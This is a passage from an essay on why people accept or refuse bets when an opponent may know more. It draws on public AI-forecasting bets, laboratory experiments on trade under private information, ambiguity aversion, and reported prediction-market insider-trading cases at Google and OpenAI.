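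The takers do not seem to have had special knowledge either. The person who accepted the even-odds bet said that being the only one to accept was probably a reason for doubt, but added, "still I foolishly think I will win". Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, gives several reasons for his change of mind, including having underestimated how well language models could reason and how quickly companies might increase their spending. He also mentions that almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines, but not that two people had accepted his bet. Barnett seems to have made an ordinary forecasting error, with at most a small contribution from the winner's curse.

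Barnett and Besiroglu chose the questions, wording and deadlines, but the terms still favoured the people who accepted. Anyone who refused because they assumed the proposers knew something gave up a good bet. One commenter later wondered whether the lack of takers showed that people with short timelines did not really believe in them. Barnett thought few people had realised how easy some of the milestones were, which would explain the refusals even if those people were sincere.

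### The bet on an AI market crash

In another case, the person who answered an open offer helped to write the terms. On 8 April 2025, Remmelt (2025) offered in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* to pay $3,125 if the AI market did not crash within a year, in return for $25,000 if it did. Remmelt wanted to restrict AI companies and planned to give any winnings to people organising against them. He had not yet defined a crash and asked readers to help him do so.

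When a reader asked why he was offering such poor odds, Remmelt said he wanted to make a profit. He had guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, without a precise definition of a crash in mind. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* thought the odds suggested optimism about AI. Another replied that a bettor should offer the least generous odds that someone will accept, which means the odds don't reveal what the bettor believes. A third thought it confused to name odds before defining the event, and "outright stupid" to trust a stranger on the internet with so much money, though Remmelt had asked for proof that the other person had $25,000.

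Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, offered to work out the details. In the bet that Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced on 8 May, Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
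- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

A ticket on a crash therefore cost about 17 cents. Remmelt, who put the probability of a crash at roughly 25%, expected to gain $2,500. Abramovitch, who put it at about 4%, expected to gain $3,800.

Remmelt first suggested measures of investment, such as the amount of venture capital going into AI. Abramovitch wanted to avoid measures that interest rates, tariffs or a general fall in the markets could affect, so he suggested the share of AI companies among the start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Remmelt described the final criteria as a compromise, and neither of them said who first proposed the revenue thresholds. But the compromise suited Abramovitch better, because Remmelt thought that a crash would most likely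 affect investment and that customers might mostly keep paying for their subscriptions. Remmelt could therefore be right about the crash and still lose the bet.

The thresholds were also very low. One commenter pointed out that they implied a fall of at least 50% in the AI companies' revenue. Anthropic was already earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in January 2025, and its revenue would have had to fall 60% below that rate. Remmelt replied that this was a trade-off for the long odds he had asked for. A bettor can reasonably accept stricter criteria in return for a larger payout. But eleven days after announcing the bet, Remmelt lowered his estimate to about one in eight, because he found it hard to imagine so many customers leaving. At that probability, his expected loss was $1,250.

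The bet nominally ran until December, but its use of annual revenue also moved the real deadline to about the end of January. A company that earned enough in January could not fall below the threshold for that year, even if it earned nothing afterwards. In early 2026, the LessWrong user Lee Bousfield pointed out that a crash was already impossible under the criteria. OpenAI had earned $13.1 billion in 2025 and ended the year at a rate of $20 billion a year, while Anthropic had reached a rate of $9 billion. At those rates, OpenAI would pass its 2026 threshold in about 29 days and Anthropic in about 16.

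Abramovitch agreed in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, said he had asked Remmelt for payment, and offered to make a similar bet again. As of November 2026, the original post by Remmelt and Marcus did not mention a payment. Abramovitch has won under the agreed criteria, but the result is little evidence about the kind of crash Remmelt thought most likely, which he expected by 2029. A different definition of a crash could easily give a different answer. In Mantic's *AI bubble pops in 2026*, for example, a sustained 20% fall in the shares of seven large technology companies counts as the bubble popping, even if AI revenue keeps growing.

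### What can make the terms fairer?

One traditional remedy is for one person to set the price and the other to choose a side, as in de Finetti's scheme. If Ben writes the question and names the price before Ann picks a side, he has less reason to tilt the question or the price. This works well when he cannot guess which side she will pick. But if Ann has publicly said that her credence is 0.75, he can guess that she will bet for the bridge and can write the rules to favor the other side. If Ann names the price instead, she faces de Finetti's own worry about better-informed opponents.

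Eliaz and Spiegler found a related advantage in not knowing which side of a bet one will end up on. They compare a bet to one business partner buying out the other. A partner who expects to sell has reason to exaggerate the value of the business, and one who expects to buy has reason to understate it, but a partner who might do either has less to gain from misstating it. In their model, this uncertainty makes it easier for people with private opinions to agree on a bet when changing the outcome would be equally costly in either direction. They assume, however, that neither person would learn anything about the event from the other's opinion, so their method doesn't protect against a bettor who has private information, such as an engineer's report.

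If a neutral third party writes the question, Ben can't add a clause about cars or footpaths, but he can still look through a hundred neutral questions and offer to bet on the one where Ann seems weakest. Neutral wording can also miss the point of a disagreement, as it did in the bet on *Time*'s cover.

Another option is to let a judge or a panel decide who has won according to what the bettors meant. Helm-Burger asked for an arbiter when he accepted his bet, and Remmelt had considered letting forum users vote on whether a crash had happened. A panel can handle cases nobody foresaw. But the bettors then have to predict the panel's decision as well as the event, and whoever knows the judges better has an advantage. The judges may also have interests of their own. If there was a dispute about the dishwashing robot, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to email the first author of the paper or video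 describing it, who might well be inclined to say the robot had succeeded.

Ann and Ben could also bet on many questions at once. If Ann bought a 65-cent ticket on each of her fifty forecasts, Ben could not pick out the ten weak ones, and she would gain $5 on average. One unlucky choice of words would also matter much less. They would still need to agree on the list, perhaps by each contributing half or by drawing questions at random from a larger set. Pooling helps less when the same mistake affects many of the questions. Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones covered mathematics, programming and robots, but someone who underestimated AI progress in general would probably be wrong about several of them. Pooling also doesn't help Ann if Ben is better informed about most of the questions, or if he never pays.

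## Do people refuse bets for this reason in experiments?

Ann has good reasons to be suspicious when Ben offers her a bet, but many people in her position may never think of them. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments, where they control what each person knows and can remove most other reasons for trading. Participants often agree to bets and trades that should make them suspicious. In other experiments, people avoid bets that nobody could be using to exploit them.

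### A market where nobody should trade

In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) had 86 Princeton students trade in pairs for 20 rounds, changing partners and roles at random. The seller owned an asset, and the buyer and seller each privately saw a random number from 0 to 100. Depending on the version, the asset was worth the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers to whoever ended up with it. Either the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it, or both named a price at the same time and traded at the seller's price if the buyer's was at least as high.

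One student's gain was always the other's loss. They also had no risk to share, because the two numbers together fixed the value exactly. Carrillo and Palfrey proved that rational traders would never trade in this situation, whatever their attitude to risk. The students traded between 17% and 32% of the time, depending on the version. This understates how often they made the mistake, because in about half the rounds the seller had the higher number, so even students who considered only their own number would have had little reason to trade. When the buyer had the higher number, they traded between 32% and 58% of the time.

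Sellers lost money on average in five of the six versions, although they could sometimes have easily avoided it. When the asset was worth the average of the two numbers, a seller who saw a 60 knew it could not be worth more than 80, so they could not lose by asking for 80. But sellers with a 60 typically asked for about 66.

For all three kinds of asset, pairs traded more often when the buyer saw the seller's price first than when both named prices at the same time. Carrillo and Palfrey could not fully explain this. A low price suggests that the seller has a low number, so one might expect buyers who have seen the price to be more careful. The result suggests that a definite offer, like the one Ann has, does not automatically make people more suspicious.

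### Cursed equilibrium

In 2005 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this kind of mistake, which they called *cursed equilibrium*. People in the model correctly predict how often others will agree to a trade, but they partly or completely ignore the connection between what others do and what others know. They act as if Ben's acceptance had nothing to do with his private information.

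Suppose a completely cursed seller in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment sees a 60, and the asset is worth the average of the seller's and buyer's numbers. The seller thinks the buyer's number is 50 on average, so the asset should be worth about 55. A price of 65 looks most profitable to the seller. A cursed buyer will pay this only with a number above 80, and those numbers average 90. When the sale goes through, the asset is therefore worth 75 on average, and the seller loses an average of 10 instead of gaining the expected 10.

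People can also be partly cursed. If α measures how cursed someone is, from 0 to 1, their credence on the assumption that the bet goes ahead is:

α × (credence from their own evidence alone) + (1 − α) × (correct credence)

In the example with one clue each, Ann's good clue gives her a credence of 2/3 that the bridge will open on time, but if Ben agrees to sell at 60 cents, her credence should be 1/2. She will buy the ticket if α is above 0.6. If α is lower, she won't buy at that price, so the mistake does her no harm.

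Carrillo and Palfrey compared the students' choices with the predictions for completely cursed traders in the versions where the seller named the price. The model correctly classified between 80% and 88% of buyers' decisions. It was less accurate for sellers. It predicted that they would break even when the asset was worth the average and make a profit when it was worth the lower number, but they lost money in both cases. It also predicted no trade when the seller had the higher number, but students traded in 11% to 15% of those rounds. Ignoring what others know seems to explain much of the students' behavior, but they also made mistakes that the model does not cover.

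### Do people learn to refuse?

Carrillo and Palfrey found no clear sign of learning, although students saw their partner's number after every round. Angrisani and colleagues did find learning in a longer experiment at University College London. Their asset was worth between 0 and 100 pence, depending on two clues and some random noise. Students first practised predicting the value from the clues. In each of the next 30 rounds, they saw one clue and named a price at which they would buy and one at which they would sell. The gap between the two prices was the range in which they refused to trade.

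In the main version, the average refusal range grew from 24 pence in the first five rounds to 39 pence in the last five, and the share of pairs who traded fell from 30% to 7%. To check that students were not simply losing interest, Angrisani and colleagues ran another version that gave both sides a real reason to trade by paying each an extra 5 pence per trade. In that version, 35% of pairs traded at the start and 31% at the end.

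The students learned mainly by losing money. In the main version, a student widened the refusal range by about 10 pence more after a loss than after a round without a trade. After a gain, the student widened it by only about 3 pence more than after a round without a trade. Someone can learn in this way that trading loses money without working out why, so the fall in trade does not show that the students had discovered the reasoning behind the theorem.

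When luck had more influence on the asset's value, students learned more slowly, and the share of pairs who traded fell only from 29% to 20%. Some of the remaining trade had causes other than a failure to think about private information. When Angrisani and colleagues gave everyone both clues, so that nobody had private information, 11% of pairs still traded in the last five rounds. Some students may have traded because they were bored, and others because they disagreed about what the clues meant.

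The length of the experiments may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. In the main version at University College London, pairs traded 26% of the time in the first ten rounds, 19% in the next ten and 11% in the last ten. The decline would have looked modest if the experiment had stopped after 20 rounds, as Carrillo and Palfrey's did. Outside the laboratory, few people make 30 similar bets in a row and see each result immediately, and someone who bets on a bridge once a year will learn much more slowly.

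Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat studied a betting game much like the five-code example, in which several steps of reasoning would lead both players to refuse. According to Angrisani and colleagues, the players bet often and cut back only slowly. Ylva Søvik repeated the experiment with some changes, including higher stakes, and found much less betting. Her players seemed to reason between two and four steps ahead.

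In the five-code example, Ann needs three steps to see that she should refuse when the code is 3, and she takes the bet if she stops after two.

Limited reasoning may not explain all of the betting. A common view is that people bet too much when they fail to think about their opponents, and too little when they are loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* (2015), Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues tested games in which the players lose money as a group. Many players bet even when limited reasoning and loss aversion should both have led them to refuse.

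### Why people agree to swap

*On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (Magnani and Oprea, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the causes of this mistake. Its experiment simplified the problem so that nobody had to name a price. Each of the 250 online participants owned a red or blue object and had a partner who owned one of the other colour. A computer picked a colour at random. The object of that colour was worth $10 and the other was worth $2. Each participant received a clue to the more valuable colour, which was right 70% of the time, and decided whether to offer a swap. If both partners agreed, they exchanged objects and each paid a $2 fee.

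Suppose Ann owns the red object and her clue indicates that the blue one is valuable. Based on her clue alone, Ben's object has a 70% chance of being the valuable one, and she expects to gain $1.20 from swapping after the fee. But if Ben also follows his clue, he will agree only if it indicates red. The clues then cancel out, the two objects are equally likely to be valuable, and Ann expects to lose the $2 fee by swapping. She should therefore refuse. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because she would be exchanging one risky object for another.

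Participants decided what to do for each clue they might receive. In some tasks they knew only their own clue, and in others they also saw their partner's. In the table, a "swap" clue suggests that the partner's object is the valuable one, and a "keep" clue suggests that the participant's own object is.

| Participant's own clue | Partner's clue | Share who agreed to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Hidden | 66% |
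| Swap | Keep | 32% |
| Keep | Swap | 18% |
| Keep | Hidden, or also "keep" | Between 10% and 20% |

With their partner's clue hidden, two thirds of participants agreed to a swap that rational traders would refuse. In the task in the second row, participants could see their partner's clue, so they didn't have to work out what the partner's agreement implied. That row covers the only pair of clues at which a swap can happen if both partners follow their own clue. About half as many participants agreed to swap in this task. Magnani and Oprea estimate that between 33% and 54% of participants ignored what their partner's agreement implied when the clue was hidden. The range is wide because some people made more than one kind of mistake, so it is hard to count each kind separately.

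Even when participants saw their partner's clue, 32% still made the mistake of agreeing to swap, because some gave too much weight to their own clue. In the second and third rows, one clue favours swapping, the other favours keeping, and both are equally reliable, so participants should have made the same choice in both cases. But they swapped nearly twice as often when their own clue favoured it. Magnani and Oprea estimate that between 14% and 32% of participants overweighted their own clue, probably because it attracted more of their attention.

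Neither of these mistakes can explain why anyone would swap when their own clue indicated they should keep their object. Between 10% and 20% of participants did so in each of the three tasks of this kind, and 33% did at least once. Magnani and Oprea put this down to imprecise thinking, which makes choices partly random. Only five people swapped in all three tasks, so not many participants can have completely misunderstood the rules.

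If partners sometimes swap by mistake, their agreement is a weaker warning, and Ann might have a good reason to swap. Participants were about four times as likely to swap when their own clue favoured it as when it did not. If Ben behaves like this, agreeing 66% of the time when his clue favours swapping and about 16% when it does not, then there is a 59% chance that his object is the valuable one when he agrees. Ann needs a chance of at least 62.5% to cover the fee, so she would still lose about 60 cents on average by swapping.

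Magnani and Oprea checked several other explanations. Participants who answered every question about the rules correctly on the first attempt were just as willing to swap as the others. Those who did well on a reasoning test were slightly more willing. Participants who expected their partners to do well on that test ignored their partners' clues just as often as the others did, which suggests that they didn't ignore the clues because of a low opinion of their partners.

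Overconfidence is a popular explanation for excessive trading in financial markets. Magnani and Oprea tested it by making the reliability of each person's clue depend on their score on the reasoning test. The clue was worthless for a person who solved none of the six puzzles and right 92% of the time for a person who solved all six. When the two clues conflicted and their own favoured swapping, 50% of participants now agreed to swap, up from 32%. Overconfidence would produce such an increase, and many participants did seem overconfident, as 40% expected to beat their partner on the test and only 22% expected to do worse.

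However, the people who expected to beat their partners were no more likely than the rest to give their own clue extra weight. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people pay even more attention to a clue based on their own ability, whether or not they think they are better than others. They measured confidence fairly crudely, from one guess about the participant's own score and one about another person's. Overconfidence does not seem to explain why people agreed to swap in this experiment, though it could still matter in other settings.

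Correcting one of the mistakes might not help much. In Magnani and Oprea's statistical model, if everyone took account of what their partner's agreement implied but still made the other two mistakes, the rate of swapping would fall by only about six percentage points. A swap would still look profitable because people would know that their partners were sometimes careless and would put too much weight on their own clue. So advice to "think about what the other person knows" may be less effective than it sounds.

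Participants had little reason to think hard, since only one in five received a bonus, and they had no chance to learn from their results. With more money and experience, they would probably have done better. But the problem was also far simpler than a real bet, in which nobody tells Ann how reliable Ben's information is. Some of the 34% who refused to swap in the basic task may have disliked the fee or preferred to keep what they had, so probably fewer than 34% refused because of what their partner's agreement implied.

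### Ellsberg's two urns

Many people avoid betting on uncertain events even when no opponent can take advantage of them, so people who usually fail to think about what others know may still refuse to bet on their opinions. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also contains 100 red and black balls, but you do not know how many are of each colour. You may choose one of four tickets, each of which pays $100 if a ball drawn from a particular urn is a particular colour.

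People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but they strictly prefer the first urn. No single set of probabilities can justify this, because if red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn, black has more than a 50% chance, so at least one ticket on the second urn is as good as any ticket on the first. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

Adverse selection would be a good reason for caution if Ben offered Ann only one ticket, say on a red ball from the second urn, because he might know that the urn contains few red balls. But in Ellsberg's problem she chooses the colour. She could toss a coin to decide, which would give her a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contained. Even if Ben knew the colour of every ball, he couldn't exploit her unless he could predict her choice or change the balls after she had made it.

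### Is ambiguity aversion a form of suspicion?

Morris argues that ambiguity aversion may come from people applying a sensible habit in the wrong place. People who are suspicious of anyone who offers them a bet avoid many bad bets without working through the reasoning each time. The same suspicion may put them off Ellsberg's second urn, where nobody can exploit them. Morris compares this habit to the mental shortcuts that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described, which work well in simple situations but cause errors in unusual ones.

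*Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (Kadane, 1992) similarly argues that choices like those in Ellsberg's problem can be consistent with ordinary decision theory if people are sceptical. For example, suppose Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that the experimenter will make sure she loses if she bets on the second urn. Her chance of winning is then 47.5% instead of 50%, so she should prefer the first urn. On this account, she prefers it because she doesn't completely trust the experimenter, not because she is making a mistake about probability.

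But a slight suspicion can explain only a slight preference. If Ann cares only about her average winnings, she would pay $50 for a ticket on the first urn. To pay only $40 for one on the second, she would have to think there was a 20% chance of cheating. That seems like a lot of suspicion for a university experiment. Morris's explanation avoids this problem, because a habit can affect people's choices even when they would admit that nobody is trying to cheat them.

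Morris suggested testing how much the effect changes when experimenters draw attention to what they stand to gain. He also proposed distinguishing suspicion from a real dislike of unknown probabilities by asking whether the same hidden information could explain all of a person's choices. Suppose Ben offers Ann two tickets on the second urn at once, one on red and one on black, for $45 each. If he knows that there are few red balls, the ticket on black is a bargain. No single fact about the urn can justify refusing both tickets, because buying both would guarantee Ann a profit of $10.

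Truman Bewley doubted that mutual suspicion explains why people bet so little. His *Knightian Decision Theory* offers a different theory of how people choose when they do not know the probabilities. Under this theory, a person who cannot say which of two options is better stays with the status quo. For example, Ann might think the chance of the bridge opening on time is somewhere between 50% and 80%, but be unable to narrow it further. She would then buy a ticket for less than 50 cents, sell one for more than 80 cents, and do nothing at prices in between.

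This gives her a range of prices at which she refuses to bet, even if nobody knows anything she doesn't. It does not by itself explain Ellsberg's problem, in which someone has to choose between two urns and neither is the status quo.

The laboratory evidence gives some support to Bewley's objection that people are too fond of their own decisions to be so suspicious. Most of Magnani and Oprea's participants failed to draw a simple conclusion from their partner's agreement, and many relied too heavily on their own clue. People who think like this are unlikely to refuse bets by working out what their opponent has learned, but Morris's habit doesn't require them to. A confident acquaintance with a $60 ticket to sell might trigger that habit even if an anonymous partner in an experiment doesn't.

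Morris also doubts that economists need ambiguity aversion to explain much of what happens in markets. Suspicion is usually reasonable in economic decisions, because someone with more information often stands to gain from them. Bewley suggested that entrepreneurs are people willing to bet on events with unknown probabilities. Morris replies that even an entrepreneur with a completely new project should ask why nobody else has tried it, since others may have considered it and found a good reason not to.

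### Feeling less competent than others

People sometimes prefer bets with unknown probabilities. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject, such as politics or football, often preferred to bet on their own judgement than on a game of chance with the same probability of winning. When they felt ignorant about a subject, they preferred the game of chance. Heath and Tversky called this the competence hypothesis. A simple dislike of unknown probabilities would not explain why a football fan wants to bet on a team, since the fan cannot know the true probability that it will win.

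In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) argued that people feel ignorant mainly when something reminds them of what they do not know. People who considered both of Ellsberg's urns valued a bet on the known urn more highly, but the difference largely disappeared when separate groups considered one urn each. Fox and Tversky also found that people became less willing to bet when they learned that experts were answering the same question, even though the experts were not betting against them.

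These findings may explain why people seem too willing to trade in some experiments and too cautious in others. Participants in the trading experiments each received a private clue, which may have made them feel informed, and nothing drew their attention to how much their partner knew. People facing Ellsberg's urns receive no private clue and can see a second urn about which they know more. People's own clues also had a larger effect when the clues depended on their reasoning ability, which fits the idea that people like to rely on what they feel competent to judge. This is not direct evidence for that idea, because Magnani and Oprea found no link between the effect and how people rated themselves against their partners.

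Feeling less competent than Ben can lead Ann to the right decision. If she learns that he is an engineer, she may become uneasy and refuse his bet, as the theory recommends. But she might feel equally uneasy about betting with her sister after hearing that engineers had discussed the bridge on television. Her sister knows no more than she does, so the unease would be a poor reason to refuse that bet.

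### Telling a habit from a calculation

When someone turns down a bet in ordinary life, it is hard to know which of these causes led to the refusal. Ann may have worked out what Ben's offer implies, but the experiments suggest that most people without training would not. She may instead dislike betting on anything uncertain, feel less competent than Ben, or remember losing her last few bets. She can also cite adverse selection afterwards, even if she didn't think of it when she refused.

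A refusal based on habit can still be correct. In the swapping task, someone who always kept their object did as well as someone who had worked through the problem. But a habit does not respond to the details that matter. If Ann has thought about what Ben may know, she should be less willing to bet after hearing that he had lunch with the bridge's engineer. She should be more willing if a neutral person chose the question and the price, and a coin toss decided which side Ben would take, because his side would then reveal nothing about the bridge. If she refuses that bet too, even though the price looks good to her and she trusts Ben to pay, her reason is probably not adverse selection.

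## What do AI insiders and professional forecasters know that others do not?

Ann has to guess whether Ben has talked to the bridge's engineer. People who argue in public about AI have to make a similar guess about employees of AI companies, who may know when a model will come out or how well it did on a test. Professional forecasters may also be dangerous opponents because they may be better at judging public evidence, even though they usually have no inside information.

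### The charges against a Google engineer

On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Spagnuolo looked at confidential company data and then bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the account risked $2,754,092 and made a profit of about $1.2 million, or about 44 cents per dollar staked. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

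The bets were about what people search for on Google, not about what AI can do. According to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, prosecutors say Spagnuolo had seen Google's 2025 Year in Search rankings, which showed that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person. If so, the people who took the other side of the bets were in the same position as someone betting on Ben's covered coin.

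Google told Axios that the engineer had used a tool available to all employees. An outsider estimating how many people could know the rankings might have counted only the small team that compiled them, and that estimate would have been far too low.

Google put Spagnuolo on leave. On 2 September 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting *Wired*, reports that he does not outright deny making money from internal information. His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not *swaps*, which are financial contracts covered by US commodities law. They also argue that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

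Another case may settle part of this argument sooner. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, pleaded not guilty to using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* on 7 December that he would soon stand trial in New York, and that the question of whether such bets are swaps would be left for the trial.

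### OpenAI and the suspicious wallets

A case at OpenAI is closer to the subject of AI progress, but much less is known about it. Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes *Wired*, notes that OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the bets were about or whether they made money.

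In the same *Wired* report, the financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets, or anonymous accounts, as suspected insider trades on events involving OpenAI since March 2023. Some were bets on when the company would release the video generator Sora and the language model GPT-5, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes a new wallet used to bet on Sam Altman's return after the board removed him as chief executive in November 2023. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet then became inactive. In the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, more than $309,000 was staked from 13 new wallets.

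Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales considered factors including the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the stake. An insider trying to hide would probably open a new account and bet heavily, but so might a rich outsider who had seen a leaked screenshot. To judge how strong this evidence is, we would need to know how many new wallets made equally large bets on OpenAI and lost. One trader could also have opened all 13 wallets, so the number of wallets is a poor guide to the number of people.

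Some traders who look suspicious may only be copying others. Polymarket's traders are anonymous, but their trades are public. In markets on major military events, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that wallets with insider-like records bet first, and that large traders and automated accounts followed. If the same happens in markets on AI, someone with no contacts at OpenAI could still be acting on inside information. Ann could protect herself from such a person fairly easily by checking the market price before accepting a private bet on a release date.

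Larger studies have similar problems. Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. It scored each wallet's bets in each market on five signals, including size, timing and profitability, and flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, far above chance, and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profits, but the win rate is partly a result of using profitability to choose the trades. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidences, and that a winning bet may have been part of a strategy that also included a losing one. They also think $143 million is too low, because their method leaves out positions under $500 and insiders who deliberately bet small amounts.

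Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified only 1,950 accounts as possible insiders. The two studies counted different things, but the gap between their totals suggests that researchers cannot yet reliably identify insiders from trades alone.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* tests another method, which looks at prices instead of traders. It measures how much of a market's total price movement happened before the public learned of the event:

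score = (price just before the event − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a ticket opens at 40 cents, costs 70 cents just before the event and ends at $1, the score is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. A high score suggests that somebody knew early. But of 12,708 markets on subjects where insiders seemed likely, only 88 produced a usable score. The score would also have missed almost all the known cases in the study's list of 32 markets with publicly documented insider cases. Only one of those markets qualified, and its score was 0.012, meaning that only about 1% of the movement came before the news. In 14 of the others, the question used words such as "strike" or "custody" so loosely that the method could not determine when the event had happened.

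So some people probably bet on secrets from AI companies, but none of these analyses gives a good estimate of how likely a particular opponent is to be one of them. That likelihood depends heavily on what the bet is about.

### Which AI questions can insiders answer?

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* argues that the risk of insider trading should be greatest when a group or institution decides the outcome, as with military action or a central bank's interest rates. Members of the group may know the decision before anyone else. The same applies to the release date of an AI model, since the company chooses the date, and engineers, marketing staff and business partners may all need to know it in advance.

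Insiders also have a large advantage in bets on test scores and other results that a company already has but hasn't published. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. It published the proof on 26 October. Suppose that on 20 October a mathematician thought there was a 2% chance that AI would prove the conjecture by the end of the month, and offered to sell anyone a ticket for 10 cents that would pay $1 if it did. To the mathematician, that would have looked like five times the fair price. For an OpenAI employee who had heard about the proof and expected the company to publish it promptly, the ticket would have been an excellent bargain.

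This advantage is smaller for questions about more distant dates. Suppose an outsider thinks a milestone is equally likely to happen in any month of the next ten years. The outsider then gives it a 5% chance of happening within six months and a 50% chance of happening within five years. An insider who knows that work on it is six months further along than the public thinks should double the first figure to 10% but raise the second by only a tenth, to 55%.

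The outsider could therefore sell a ticket on the five-year question for 56 cents, even to this insider, and still expect a small profit. Selling a ticket on the six-month question for 9 cents would look like a good deal but lose money on average.

Some secrets matter for longer than six months. If a company has found a training method that will speed up progress for years, its employees know something useful about the five-year question too. But it is hard to turn a promising method into a probability, and people who have seen the same internal results may disagree about what they mean. Inside knowledge is also less useful when the outcome depends on people outside the company. An engineer may know next month's model very well and still have little idea how many accountants will use it in 2035.

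Public forecasts by the leaders of AI companies are some evidence that insiders can see further ahead than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. Readers who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

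However, the leaders made these forecasts in public. Other people could have used them but mostly chose not to, perhaps because someone selling AI has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The forecasts' success therefore doesn't show that outsiders lacked the information they needed. Leaders who always predict rapid progress would also do well in any period of rapid progress, even without secret information.

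### How rules change who is left to bet

Companies and prosecutors now give insiders good reasons not to bet. OpenAI forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets, and Google called Spagnuolo's alleged conduct a serious breach of its policies. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that Kalshi will collect employment details from people who want to trade certain sensitive contracts. Polymarket says it has referred dozens of wallets to the authorities.

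If these measures work, an offer to bet is less likely to come from someone who knows the outcome. In an earlier example, about 34% of the offers Ann receives come from such people. If fear of dismissal stops nine in ten of them from offering, the share falls to 5%. With a credence of 0.70, Ann would then refuse only at prices between 68 and 72 cents.

But the rules do not deter everyone equally. A named employee who publicly offered to bet on their company's next release date would risk an investigation, so such an offer probably comes from someone who does not know the date. An anonymous trader runs a smaller risk. The insiders who still bet anonymously are probably those who care least about the rules or are most confident they won't be caught, and they may bet more to make up for the risk. The fall from 34% to 5% is therefore more plausible for a public bet between two named people than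 for a trade on Polymarket.

The courts could also weaken the deterrent. Mitts and Ofir point out that US wire fraud law requires the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner, a point Spagnuolo's motion also makes. They doubt existing law covers many of the suspicious trades they describe. If judges agree with Spagnuolo's lawyers, the main risk of such trades for an engineer outside the United States might be losing a job.

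Employees of AI companies can also disagree honestly about AI. Someone who works on one model may have strong opinions about a competitor's model while knowing nothing about it. Ann should ask whether an employee's job would give them the answer to the question they are betting on. For example, working for a famous laboratory is weak evidence that someone knows what next year's unemployment rate will be.

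### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

The best-known professional forecasters are *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events. They work mostly from public information, so a rule against using company secrets would not affect them. A researcher might still hesitate to bet against someone who has been right about hundreds of other questions.

Professional forecasters have a poor recent record on AI. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, by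 the end of 2026. It reached that level in April. Forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

Todd was also assessing his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. He admits the error, which makes it less likely that he chose the examples to flatter himself. But nearly all of his examples depend on how fast AI was improving, and if progress had slowed in 2025, the same superforecasters might have looked wise.

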